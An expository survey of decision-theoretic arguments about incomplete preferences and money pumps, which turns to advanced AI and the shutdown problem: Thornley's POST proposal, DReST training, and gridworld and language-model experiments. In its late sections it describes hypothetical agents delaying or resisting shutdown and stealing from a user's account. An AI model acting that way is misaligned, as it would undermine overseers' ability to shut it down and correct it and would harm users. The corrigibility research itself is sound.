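The first result holds because an exploiter can force a short-sighted agent from A to A− only through a chain of swaps in which the agent strictly prefers each new item to the last. Such an agent would have the preferences A− ≻ … ≻ A as well as A ≻ A−, a cycle that Suzumura consistency excludes.

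Petersen's proposition is consistent with Gustafsson's claim to have a forcing pump for completeness, because Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences compel it to accept a loss. The agent's preferences don't compel this in the Precaution Money Pump. A short-sighted agent holding A would refuse both A− and A−−, because it likes them less. Gustafsson's agent accepts A− because it looks ahead and obeys his principle of precaution. Someone who accepts that principle can also accept Petersen's proposition.

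The second result, about an agent that plans ahead, is the one that answers the charge of dominated strategies. Its proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent is Suzumura consistent and the tree is finite, so by Bradley's theorem at least one plan is acceptable at the start. The agent sets out on one of these, which leads to some outcome X.
2. At the next node X is still available and has fewer rivals. Removing rivals can't make an acceptable option unacceptable, so X still meets condition (a).
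3. X was acceptable at the start, so no other plan was more choiceworthy then. X therefore meets condition (b) too.
4. Suppose some other plan leads to Y, which was not acceptable at the start. X was, so X was more choiceworthy than Y, and Y fails condition (b).
5. The agent may therefore follow any plan that was acceptable at the start and is still available, and no others. The same reasoning applies at every later node.

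The agent may change its mind from X to another outcome that was acceptable at the start. But it never ends up with an outcome when it prefers another one in the tree, so its course of action is never dominated.

Wentworth had suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because small decision trees leave out most possible trades. When a reader raised this with Petersen, he answered that his results require no assumptions about the number of choices or options in a tree.

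Chance makes comparing plans more complicated, because a plan must cover every way that chance might turn out. Suppose a coin toss decides the agent's options. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between A and the outcome C = (4, 4) from the background section. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between B and C.

| After heads | After tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | (5, 5) |
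| A | C | (7, 2) |
| C | B | (2, 7) |
| C | C | (4, 4) |

DSM rules out taking C either way at the start, because that plan is worse on both functions than taking A after heads and B after tails. An agent that looked only at its remaining options wouldn't notice this, since it has preferential gaps between A and C and between B and C. Taking C after heads is also part of the third plan, and taking C after tails is part of the second, and both of those plans are acceptable. So even a DSM agent may be disposed to take C however the coin lands if it re-plans after the toss without keeping track of which complete plan it is following.

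The assumption about chances excludes cases where a later choice affects an earlier probability. In one family of these puzzles, a predictor decides whether to fill a transparent box by forecasting what the agent will do when it sees the contents. Petersen's result for backward induction also covers such cases.

Backward induction fails when the agent has no preference at a later node. Petersen uses a remedy from Rabinowicz, which splits the problem into parts that each assume a different choice at that node, and the agent then compares the solutions. With Strong Maximality alone, this can still go wrong. In the example of the three students, suppose the teacher can give the prize to Carol now or move on to a choice between Ann and Bob. She would choose Ann over Bob, so backward induction drops Bob and leaves her comparing Carol with Ann, whom she hasn't ranked against each other. She may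 therefore pick Carol, because her only reason to exclude Carol was that Carol ranks equal to Bob, who ranks below Ann, and Bob is no longer in the comparison. DSM prevents this because condition (b) refers back to the full set of plans, where Ann was acceptable and Carol wasn't.

For a resolute agent, which carries out its original plan whatever it prefers later, Petersen thought no formal proof was necessary.

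### Whether the gaps disappear in practice

A rule that protects an agent by looking back at earlier options may also determine more and more of its choices. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. After enough decisions, an agent that uses DSM might behave just like one with complete preferences. Steiner and others had raised this concern about Thornley's policy.

Petersen and Eric Chen, his co-author for this part, give a conceptual argument rather than a theorem for the case where an agent knows its decision tree or has probabilities for how it might continue. The argument depends on Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choice the agent actually makes. An agent with a gap between A and B may take either, and taking B doesn't make B mandatory. If the tree contains further choices between A and B, plans ending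 in A and plans ending in B were all acceptable from the start.

The small tree looks like a counterexample, since an agent that has given up A reliably takes B over A−. Petersen and Chen reply that A− was never acceptable while A was in the tree, so the agent has lost nothing it was previously free to choose. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

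New decisions don't change this as long as the agent gave them some probability, because they are then part of the original tree and the agent's plan already covered them.

### Options the agent never considered

The argument fails if something happens that the agent had never considered, because its plan can't have covered it. Petersen proved several results for this case, but only for decision trees without chance events.

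Suppose first that the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but offers no new outcomes. For example, the agent sees a choice between A and B, takes B, and discovers that it can choose between A and B again. It can still take either. In general, if no new outcomes appear, every outcome the agent was free to choose at the start stays permitted for as long as it is available.

Unforeseen options can make an agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes choose as if it preferred one of them. An agent choosing between A and B takes B, and is then unexpectedly offered a swap of B for A−. Petersen extends DSM to the enlarged tree, so that the agent never picks an outcome worse than one it knew it could have had. The agent therefore keeps B, because A− is worse than the A it turned down. Another agent with the same preferences that had never turned down A could take A−. Petersen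 accepts that this is trammelling.

These results require full transitivity. Without it, an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. It might then choose C over A and later discover that it can swap C for B, which is worse than the A it turned down.

Petersen then proved a limit on how far trammelling can go. If the agent has a preferential gap between every two available outcomes, and prefers nothing at all to any of them, it may still choose any of them, no matter how many surprises there have been.

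To work out how often this happens, Petersen divides outcomes into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. Suppose it collects red, blue and green tokens worth 1 to 100 points, prefers more points within each colour, and cannot compare tokens of different colours. Each colour is then a class, and the best token in each is worth 100 points. However many tokens the agent has turned down, its choice among those three stays open. Petersen describes the number of classes as an upper limit on how far an agent's preferences can become complete, but the proposition gives a minimum number of outcomes among which choice stays open.

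That minimum can be small. Of the 30,000 pairs of tokens of different colours, the guarantee covers only the three in which both tokens are worth 100. The other gaps may last too, but any of them can close if the agent has turned down certain options. For example, an agent that has refused a red token worth 60 must choose a blue one worth 50 over a red one worth 55. If there were no highest value, the guarantee wouldn't cover any pair.

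The division into classes also excludes many ordinary gaps. The agent with two utility functions can't compare A with B, but after ten sourings A becomes (0, −10), which ranks below both. That outcome would have to share a class with both A and B, although A and B can't share a class with each other. The more basic result still holds for such agents, and they can still choose among the very best outcomes, but we can't find the number of those outcomes by counting classes.

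### Wentworth's objection

A couple of months later, Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined trammelling in the wrong way. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Nobody can predict which plan it will pick, but Wentworth didn't think this kept the agent from being trammelled. By the same reasoning, an agent whose preferences gradually become complete wouldn't be trammelled either, as long as nobody knew in advance which preferences it would end up with. He concluded that DSM "just frontloads all the trammelling".

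Petersen answered that he uses "trammelling" to mean a shrinking set of permitted options, and that picking a plan doesn't shrink that set. An agent that takes B when choosing from A, A+ and B might take A+ if it faced the same choice again, so it doesn't strictly prefer B to A+. It isn't indifferent between the two either, since it might still take A+ when choosing from A+, B and B+.

He gave another reader an example within a single tree. The agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items. Suppose each sweetening adds one point on both functions, and a pair's score on each function is the sum of its two items' scores.

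| First choice | Second choice | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (21, 1) |
| B+ | A+ | (12, 12) |
| B+ | B | (1, 21) |
| A | B | (10, 10) |

Only the last pair is dominated. An agent that takes A first must therefore take A+ second, but an agent that takes B+ first can still take either option second.

So Wentworth's description isn't quite accurate. DSM doesn't bind the agent to its original plan, because every acceptable plan remains permitted until the agent's own moves make it unavailable. His point about what an observer would see is harder to answer. Each of the three acceptable pairs is best under some weighting of the two functions, so an observer can never detect a preferential gap from a single run. Along with this example, Petersen had argued that anyone can rationalise a decision afterwards, but that predicting new decisions is harder, and that the incomplete description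 works better for this. The reader agreed that incomplete preferences are useful for prediction, but replied that if complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, one might as well build an agent that has them.

Wentworth then restated his question in terms of behaviour, asking whether an agent that uses DSM would pay to improve A to A+, and B to B+, while turning down every costly opportunity to move between the two kinds of outcome. Petersen thought the trammelling results gave some reason for optimism, but he couldn't give a definite answer because he hadn't worked out how DSM would combine with the other rules in Thornley's proposal.

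One commenter described a tree in which DSM seems to force a choice between options the agent has no preference between, at least at intermediate steps. The agent can have A, or take B and later trade it for A+. DSM excludes A, because A+ is better. Petersen pointed out that the agent may finish with either A+ or B, so neither is mandatory. The commenter replied that the first step is still forced, since the agent has to take B rather than A despite having no preference between them. Both are right, because DSM lets the agent choose freely between the best final outcomes but not between the routes to them. An agent with no preference between two kinds of outcome may therefore still have a decisive reason to take one in order to get the other.

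### Neither required nor predicted

Petersen's theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead an agent into dominated strategies. Gustafsson makes a different claim in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that rationality requires completeness. Condition (b) conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, just as Thornley's policy does, and the theorems don't imply that an agent that ignores the condition makes a mistake.

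*Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, continues this work. Its abstract on PhilPeople contrasts Aumann's doubts about completeness with the common view that rationality requires consistency over time, and presents a characterisation of the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. If rationality does require consistency over time, a result like this could support the claim that agents with incomplete preferences ought to follow a rule of this kind. But a defender of separability would reply that agents ought not to have incomplete preferences at all.

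The theorems also do not make it likely that a real agent would use DSM. A DSM agent has to compare complete plans and remember which were acceptable at the start, and it could get the same protection from dominated strategies by maximising either of its two utility functions.

The results about trammelling also assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed. If further training or the agent's own changes to itself removed a preferential gap that it had no reason to preserve, none of Petersen's bounds would apply.

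## Gustafsson's 2025 argument and other costs of incomplete preferences

Thornley's policy and DSM keep an agent with preferential gaps from paying for nothing, but both conflict with Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson has since published a second argument, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness* (2025), in *Theory and Decision*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, cite it alongside the 2022 pump and explain that someone might accept the money pump against cyclic preferences but not the ones against gaps, because the latter need more assumptions. So even on Gustafsson's account, the case for completeness is less secure than the case against cycles.

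Petersen proves that no finite tree without chance events, however its offers are arranged, can make a Suzumura consistent DSM agent pay for nothing. An argument that uses such a tree against this agent therefore needs a further premise about how agents choose. The premise might be that a rational agent ignores the options it has refused, which is separability again. It might instead be that agents do in fact ignore those options, but that is false of any agent that reliably follows Thornley's policy.

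In his 2023 exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson also argued that an agent can avoid pumps for completeness by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them isn't enough to recommend Thornley's policy unless one already assumes that gaps are rational. This doesn't undermine Thornley's claim that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. But it means that some other drawback of having gaps could decide the matter in favour of completeness. Several philosophers have looked for such drawbacks in the way agents with gaps compare gambles.

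### A dominance rule that leads to a cycle

One commenter objected to Thornley's view that an agent may keep A even if swapping it for B would give the agent a 50% chance of being offered A+. If the offer comes, the swap leads to A+, which is better than A. Otherwise, it leads to B, which the agent doesn't rank below A.

The commenter was relying on a general rule, that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is better in some state of the world and not worse in any, where a gap counts as "not worse". Thornley replied that this rule leads to cyclic preferences. His example needs one chance event with two possible results, which can have any probabilities above zero:

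| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| G | B− | A+ |
| A | A | A |
| H | A− | B+ |

The rule ranks each prospect above the next, and the last above the first:

- B beats G, because B is better than B− in state 1 and there is a gap between B and A+ in state 2.
- G beats A, because there is a gap between B− and A in state 1 and A+ is better than A in state 2.
- A beats H, because A is better than A− in state 1 and there is a gap between A and B+ in state 2.
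- H beats B, because there is a gap between A− and B in state 1 and B+ is better than B in state 2.

All the comparisons hold with the same two states, though the commenter suspected that Thornley had switched states between them. An agent that followed the rule would have a strict preference cycle, B ≻ G ≻ A ≻ H ≻ B, and a four-option version of the Upfront Money Pump would force it to pay.

Francis and Gustafsson reject the same rule, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality, with an example that has three equally likely states:

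| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ beats G₂ because of state 1, G₂ beats G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ beats G₁ because of state 3. For each pair, in each of the other two states, there is a gap between the two gambles' outcomes. Yet all three gambles offer the same one-in-three chances of A+, A and B.

The cycle is better evidence against the rule than against gaps, though someone convinced of the rule could conclude that rational agents have no gaps. The rule is appealing because, under complete preferences, an outcome that isn't worse must be at least as good. With gaps, that no longer follows. For the agent with two utility functions, if each sweetening or souring counts as one point on both, B is ahead of G by one point on each function in state 1. In state 2, G is ahead by 11 points on the first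 function and behind by 9 on the second, but the rule gives this large difference no weight. Thornley keeps the ordinary dominance principle, which applies only if one gamble's outcome is at least as preferred in every state, and which doesn't produce the cycle.

### Comparing chances or comparing states

A weaker rule avoids the cycle because it never requires a preference. Under Statewise Maximality, if an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over the other's in every state, it may also lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. This sounds harmless, but it conflicts with another attractive principle in a puzzle that philosophers call opaque sweetening:

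| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened and flipped | B+ | A+ |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has a preferential gap between the two gambles' outcomes, so Statewise Maximality allows the agent to have no preference between the gambles. But the second gamble offers sweetened versions of the first gamble's prizes with the same probabilities.

Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the second gamble. It says that one gamble is preferred to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle looks obvious when the outcomes are amounts of money. A fair coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails, because it gives equal chances of $4 and $2 rather than equal chances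 of $3 and $1.

Defenders of Statewise Maximality point out that an agent facing the puzzle knows it would have no preference once it learned how the coin had landed. They ask why it shouldn't adopt the attitude of its better-informed self now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails for similar attitudes. Suppose one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent knows it won't be indifferent between their outcomes once the coin has landed, but it should be indifferent between the gambles now. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out knows one of the bets will turn out better than staying out, but it may still be irrational to bet.

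Their positive argument starts from outcomes the agent can compare. Let A be eating an apple, B eating an orange, and P eating poison. Poison is worse than either fruit in every respect. If an agent will get the apple on one side of a fair coin and poison on the other, it shouldn't matter which side is which. The same goes for the orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson show that it then can't matter for the apple and the orange either. In their proof, the three states are equally likely:

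| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | poison |
| G₂ | poison | orange | apple |
| G₃ | orange | poison | apple |
| G₄ | orange | apple | poison |

1. G₁ and G₂ have the same outcome in state 2 and swap apple and poison in the other two states. By the Sure-Thing Principle, the agent can ignore state 2, so it is indifferent between them.
2. G₂ and G₃ differ only by a swap of orange and poison, so the agent is indifferent between these too.
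3. G₃ and G₄ differ only by another swap of apple and poison, so the agent is again indifferent.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. They have the same outcome in state 3, so it doesn't matter which of the other states brings the apple and which the orange.

The agent is therefore indifferent between the plain gamble in the puzzle and a flipped version that pays B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this flipped version however the coin lands, so the agent must also prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

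Francis and Gustafsson respond to the worry that an agent who can measure how much better each fruit is than poison might also be able to compare the fruits, and so have no gap in its preferences. They deny that "how much better" has to be a single number. With two utility functions, the apple could be 20 points better than poison on the first and 10 on the second, while the orange is 10 points better on the first and 20 on the second.

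They think it is "far from clear" that incomplete preferences are rational, but hold that if such preferences are rational, Statewise Maximality is false. Rejecting Statewise Maximality removes a problem for Stochastic Dominance without creating one for preferential gaps. The agent with two utility functions already complies with Stochastic Dominance, since the sweetened gamble has expected scores of (6, 6) and the plain one (5, 5).

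### Preferring a gamble to something none of its prizes beats

Negative Dominance poses a more serious problem. It allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if the agent prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Opaque sweetening doesn't violate this principle, because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though the two never occur in the same state.

In Lederman's example, a consumer of apples and oranges can keep their current holdings, (0, 0), or toss a coin between getting four apples for two oranges, (4, −2), and getting four oranges for two apples, (−2, 4). On average, the toss brings one more of each fruit, which is clearly better than no change. But the consumer will get only one of the trades, and they prefer neither to their current holdings. Lederman infers that they shouldn't prefer the toss either.

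Independence makes this hard to maintain. Suppose that whenever the consumer can rank two bundles, they are indifferent between a fair toss for them and the average of the two. Suppose also that Independence covers indifference and works in both directions, so that mixing the same prospect into two options never creates or removes indifference. A short derivation then leads from bundles the consumer can rank to the pair they can't:

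1. The consumer ranks (4, 4) above (4, −2), so a toss between them is as good as (4, 1). In the same way, a toss between (−2, 4) and (−2, −2) is as good as (−2, 1).
2. A toss between (4, 1) and (−2, 1) is as good as (1, 1). By Independence, so is an equal chance of all four original bundles.
3. We can regroup those four bundles as a toss between two gambles, the consumer's original one and a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2). The latter is as good as (1, 1).
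4. So an even chance of the original gamble or (1, 1) is as good as (1, 1). By Independence, the original gamble is also as good as (1, 1), which the consumer prefers to (0, 0).

This resembles the argument about poison in that both use a principle for ignoring what two gambles share to extend judgements about comparable outcomes to incomparable ones. Lederman also shows that the conflict arises even without exact averaging. It still requires that someone can have no preference for or against either of two trades but have a preference about a compromise between them, as the consumer does with (1, 1).

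Lederman proves that without Independence, a theory with incomplete preferences can satisfy both Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson keep the Sure-Thing Principle and reject Negative Dominance. Their counterexample is a choice between two offers for the same job. One is a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the definite offer, since it is better on average in both respects, but might not prefer it to either package in the toss.

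Putting a price on a day of holiday explains how this can happen. The definite offer is better than the package with 55 days at any price below $3,000, and better than the package with 5 days at any price above about $1,333, so at every price it is better than at least one of them. If the person considers every price from $1,000 to $4,000 reasonable, they have a gap between the definite offer and each package, but the definite offer is better than the toss at all of these prices. Every complete ranking they might adopt satisfies Negative Dominance, but neither package is worse than the definite offer on all of these rankings.

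This makes Negative Dominance doubtful for agents whose preferences have gaps because they accept several rates of exchange. Lederman is right that the principle holds in every plausible theory of complete preferences. But in those theories it follows from a very weak dominance principle, that lottery A can't be better than lottery B if every outcome of B is at least as good as every outcome of A. When preferences have gaps, that derivation fails, and Negative Dominance has to rely on the thought that the agent gets only one outcome. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the agent should care about outcomes because of the money or holidays they contain, and that preferring one outcome overall has no further importance.

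### Gaps between two people's lives

Lederman later used Negative Dominance against incompleteness itself. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), which he wrote with Christian Tarsney and Dean Spears, combines Negative Dominance with a weak form of ex ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

Suppose A and B are now lives that a person might lead, and neither is better for that person than the other. A coin toss decides the lives of two people:

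| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | A+ | B |
| First | Bob | B | A |
| Second | Ann | A | B |
| Second | Bob | A | B |

Ann's prospects are better in the first lottery, because she gets A+ instead of A on heads and the same life on tails. Bob has an even chance of A or B in both lotteries. The Pareto principle therefore implies that the first lottery is better. But if we compare either outcome of the first lottery with either outcome of the second, at least one person has A or A+ in one and B in the other. If those lives are incomparable for the person who leads them, the outcomes seem incomparable too. Negative Dominance then implies that the first lottery is not better.

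Giving up Independence, as Lederman did in the fruit case, no longer helps, because this argument uses Negative Dominance but not Independence. If we add the two people's scores on each utility function, the first lottery averages (10.5, 10.5) and the second averages (10, 10). An agent that requires both functions to agree would therefore prefer the first lottery and violate Negative Dominance, as it does in the job example. The argument also concerns which outcomes are better for a group of people, so it bears on an agent's preferences only if the agent cares about more than one person in this way.

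### Picking without coordination

An agent with gaps can also do badly without facing a series of offers. Suppose it has an equal chance of facing one of two problems. In the first it chooses between (10, 0) and (0, 6), and in the second between (6, 0) and (0, 10). The agent has a gap between the two options in each problem, so it may take either. If it tosses a coin whichever problem it faces, its expected scores are (4, 4). If it plans to take (10, 0) in the first problem and (0, 10) in the second, its expected scores are (5, 5).

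*Choosing how to choose* proves a general result of this kind for agents with several probability functions instead of several utility functions. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has precise probabilities for which decision problem it will face. Under these assumptions, picking at random among options the agent hasn't ruled out is a strategy that the agent should rule out. The same applies to an agent that is merely uncertain how it will pick, if this uncertainty amounts to randomising. The paper concludes that agents should coordinate how they settle their gaps.

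This problem comes from careless picking, and an agent can avoid it without filling any gap in its preferences. But a well-coordinated agent then chooses as some agent with complete preferences would, both within a single decision tree and across the range of problems it expects to face.

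## What the dispute implies for predictions about advanced AI

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson makes a claim about what rationality requires, and people often fail to meet those requirements. So even a sound money pump for completeness would not by itself show that advanced AI will have complete preferences.

### From a requirement to a prediction

Predicting that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences because rationality requires them takes three further assumptions. The first is that preferential gaps would lead to losses in situations the system actually encounters. The second is that whatever shapes the system, such as its training or competition between products, responds to those losses. The third is that the response is to fill the gaps, although a policy like Thornley's would also prevent the losses.

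*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a version of this reasoning for AI systems roughly as capable as humans. The first premise is that there is a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. The second is that such systems won't be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make them competent and will keep and improve the most capable ones, and exploitability makes systems less competent. The third is that knowing a system acts like an expected utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

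Bales concludes that the argument fails, but mainly because of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 0.001% risk. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, and Bales doubts that a capable system would have to avoid it. For example, a system that cares about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might pay a fixed price for any reduction in the risk of infinite suffering.

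Bales comments on completeness only in a footnote, where he says he suspects the money-pump argument succeeds if the aim is to model a system's behaviour. He takes Thornley to be asking instead whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales's suspicion is reasonable for any single run through a decision tree. But the next run may require a different utility function, as with Thornley's agent, so a model that fits past behaviour may not predict new choices.

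*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the prediction more broadly. It argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that assuming they do tells us little about how an AI system will behave. It suggests that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but don't fit any single utility function. If such designs are possible, advanced AI need not have complete preferences. Whether developers will choose them depends on what sells and what is easy to train.

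In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts had already concluded, more modestly, that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent but do not imply that it must be coherent. The prediction then depends on how strong this pressure is and whether it acts on preferential gaps in particular.

### What training rewards

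Suppose a developer trains an agent on the small tree from the background section, where it can keep A or give it up for a choice between A− and B. The reward is 10 for A or B and 9 for A−. An agent that always keeps A earns 10 every time, and so does one that chooses randomly between A and B but never takes A−. Training that penalises only dominated outcomes favours neither agent, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to fill the gaps in its preferences rather than learn Thornley's policy.

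Most training penalises more than that, because it gives every outcome a number. If A+ earns 11 and B earns 10, an agent that chooses randomly between them earns 10.5 on average, and training will push it towards always taking A+. This removes the preferential gap without an exploiter or a series of trades. In the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, there is always a best policy that never randomises.

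Human feedback can have a similar effect. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who rate chatbot answers usually have to pick the better of two and cannot call them incomparable. Developers use these choices to train a model that scores answers, then use the scores to train the chatbot. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people are forced to choose between incomparable answers, the system will model them as less than fully rational, because they may choose differently next time. It therefore learns to treat a real gap in their preferences as a mistake.

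An agent trained on a single number has an incentive to rank options by that number, and it won't resist losing the gaps in its preferences if it has no reason to protect them. This is the strongest case for expecting complete preferences, and it doesn't depend on a money pump.

However, training acts only on the choices that come up, and what an agent learns from them may not extend to options it has never had to compare. More importantly, developers decide what to reward. If they want an agent to keep certain gaps in its preferences, they can design a reward that makes choosing randomly the best thing to do. So if advanced AI has complete preferences, the most likely reason is that developers used ordinary rewards when they could have used different ones.

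### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley wants developers to deliberately give AI systems preferential gaps to keep them from resisting shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) quotes Thornley's statement of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

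Thornley proved two results, summarised by Benavoli and colleagues, that make this look difficult. The first is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second is that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

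The difficulty of keeping an agent neutral about shutdown depends on whether its preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run, after which someone shuts it down, and a longer one. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent, so any slight improvement to either run will make it prefer that run, and it will want to keep running or to shut down accordingly. To keep it neutral, developers would have to balance the two runs exactly in every situation. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the runs, improving one of them need not create a preference.

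Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until its shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths. No improvement, however large, would make it prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one, whereas the gap between A and B for the agent with two utility functions closed after ten sourings.

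An agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Even if Gustafsson is right that sticking to the plan isn't rational, an engineer's only requirement is that training produces an agent that does it.

### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

By "lacks a preference", Thornley means that the agent chooses randomly. One might worry that a POST-agent would then resist shutdown half the time. But agents in the real world rarely choose directly between a short run and a long one. They choose between actions that make an early shutdown more or less likely, as in this example from *Towards shutdownable agents*, in which an AI system is summarising a legal case:

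| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the work | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Also write a script that delays shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script. But writing it takes time away from the summary, which lowers the score by two points whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Neutrality, which forbids accepting such a loss just to change how likely each trajectory length is. A neutral agent compares scores only between trajectories of the same length, so it would not write the script.

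To get from POST to Neutrality, Thornley first extends the gaps from trajectories to lotteries over them, using Negative Dominance among other conditions. He then assumes that an agent won't pay to change the probabilities of outcomes between which it has no preference. For instance, if a wheel determines which ice cream you get and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

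Not every agent with gaps satisfies this assumption. The agent with two utility functions has no preference between A (10, 0) and B (0, 10), and an equal chance of each has expected scores of (5, 5). Suppose it can give up one point on both functions to raise the chance of A to 90%. Its expected scores are then (8, 0), which is better on the first function and worse on the second, so it may do so. Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. Thornley only needs trained agents to meet these conditions, and he argues that training will discourage wasteful sacrifices anyway. But the example shows that a gap between trajectory lengths is not enough on its own to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

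With some further conditions, Thornley derives the stronger result that the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. He expects competent agents to assign some probability to every trajectory length whatever they do, and this agent's preferences among options of that kind are complete. So an agent could have complete preferences over everything it will choose between and still not resist shutdown. Anyone who predicts resistance needs to know how the agent values different trajectory lengths, as well as whether it maximises something.

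Neutrality can lead an agent to choose an option with a much lower expected value. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent is trying to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another $100, whichever it chose. The legal option has an expected value of $100 and stealing has an expected value of $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

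Thorstad objects that a POST-agent can miss out on arbitrarily large gains. Suppose pressing a button would let the agent run for five steps instead of two and collect more coins. The agent still chooses randomly whether to press it, however many coins the extra time would bring. This loss is hard to avoid while keeping the benefit, since an agent that would stay on for a large enough gain would also resist shutdown for one.

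Thorstad also doubts that the benefits of POST justify its drawbacks. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that hasn't received a request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares even moderately about people would take it into account. Thorstad thinks Thornley needs a further argument to show that advanced agents would ignore such a warning. That is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe. But Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case agents don't care what people want, and such a safeguard can be worth having even if this indifference is unlikely.

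Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. Their agent ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task. It therefore doesn't need preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, but developers would have to train it to recognise everything that counts as evading the instruction.

### Training for gaps

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward designed to produce POST in simple agents that move around small grids and collect coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

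Under the DReST reward, an agent attempts the same task many times, 32 in the 2026 experiments, and can't tell what it chose on earlier attempts. The reward for each attempt depends on how well the agent did compared with the best possible result for the trajectory length it chose. The more often the agent has already chosen that length, the more the reward is discounted. The agent therefore does best by varying the length, and since it can't see its earlier choices, it has to choose at random.

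In the gridworlds, agents could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. On grids they hadn't trained on, DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 with two training algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64%. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

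For the language models, the team wrote 2,048 prompts. Each describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asks the model to choose when it will be shut down. Most prompts also let the model choose between better and worse work. In October 2026 the team replaced its original results after finding that the order of the options had influenced some of them. In the new experiments, the team randomised the order and used larger models, which reasoned briefly before answering.

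After DReST training, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. They still chose the better work almost every time. The team then gave them choices that involve probabilities, like the one about the legal summary. Training had included no choices of this kind. The table gives the share of answers in which a model gave something up to delay shutdown. In the small-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

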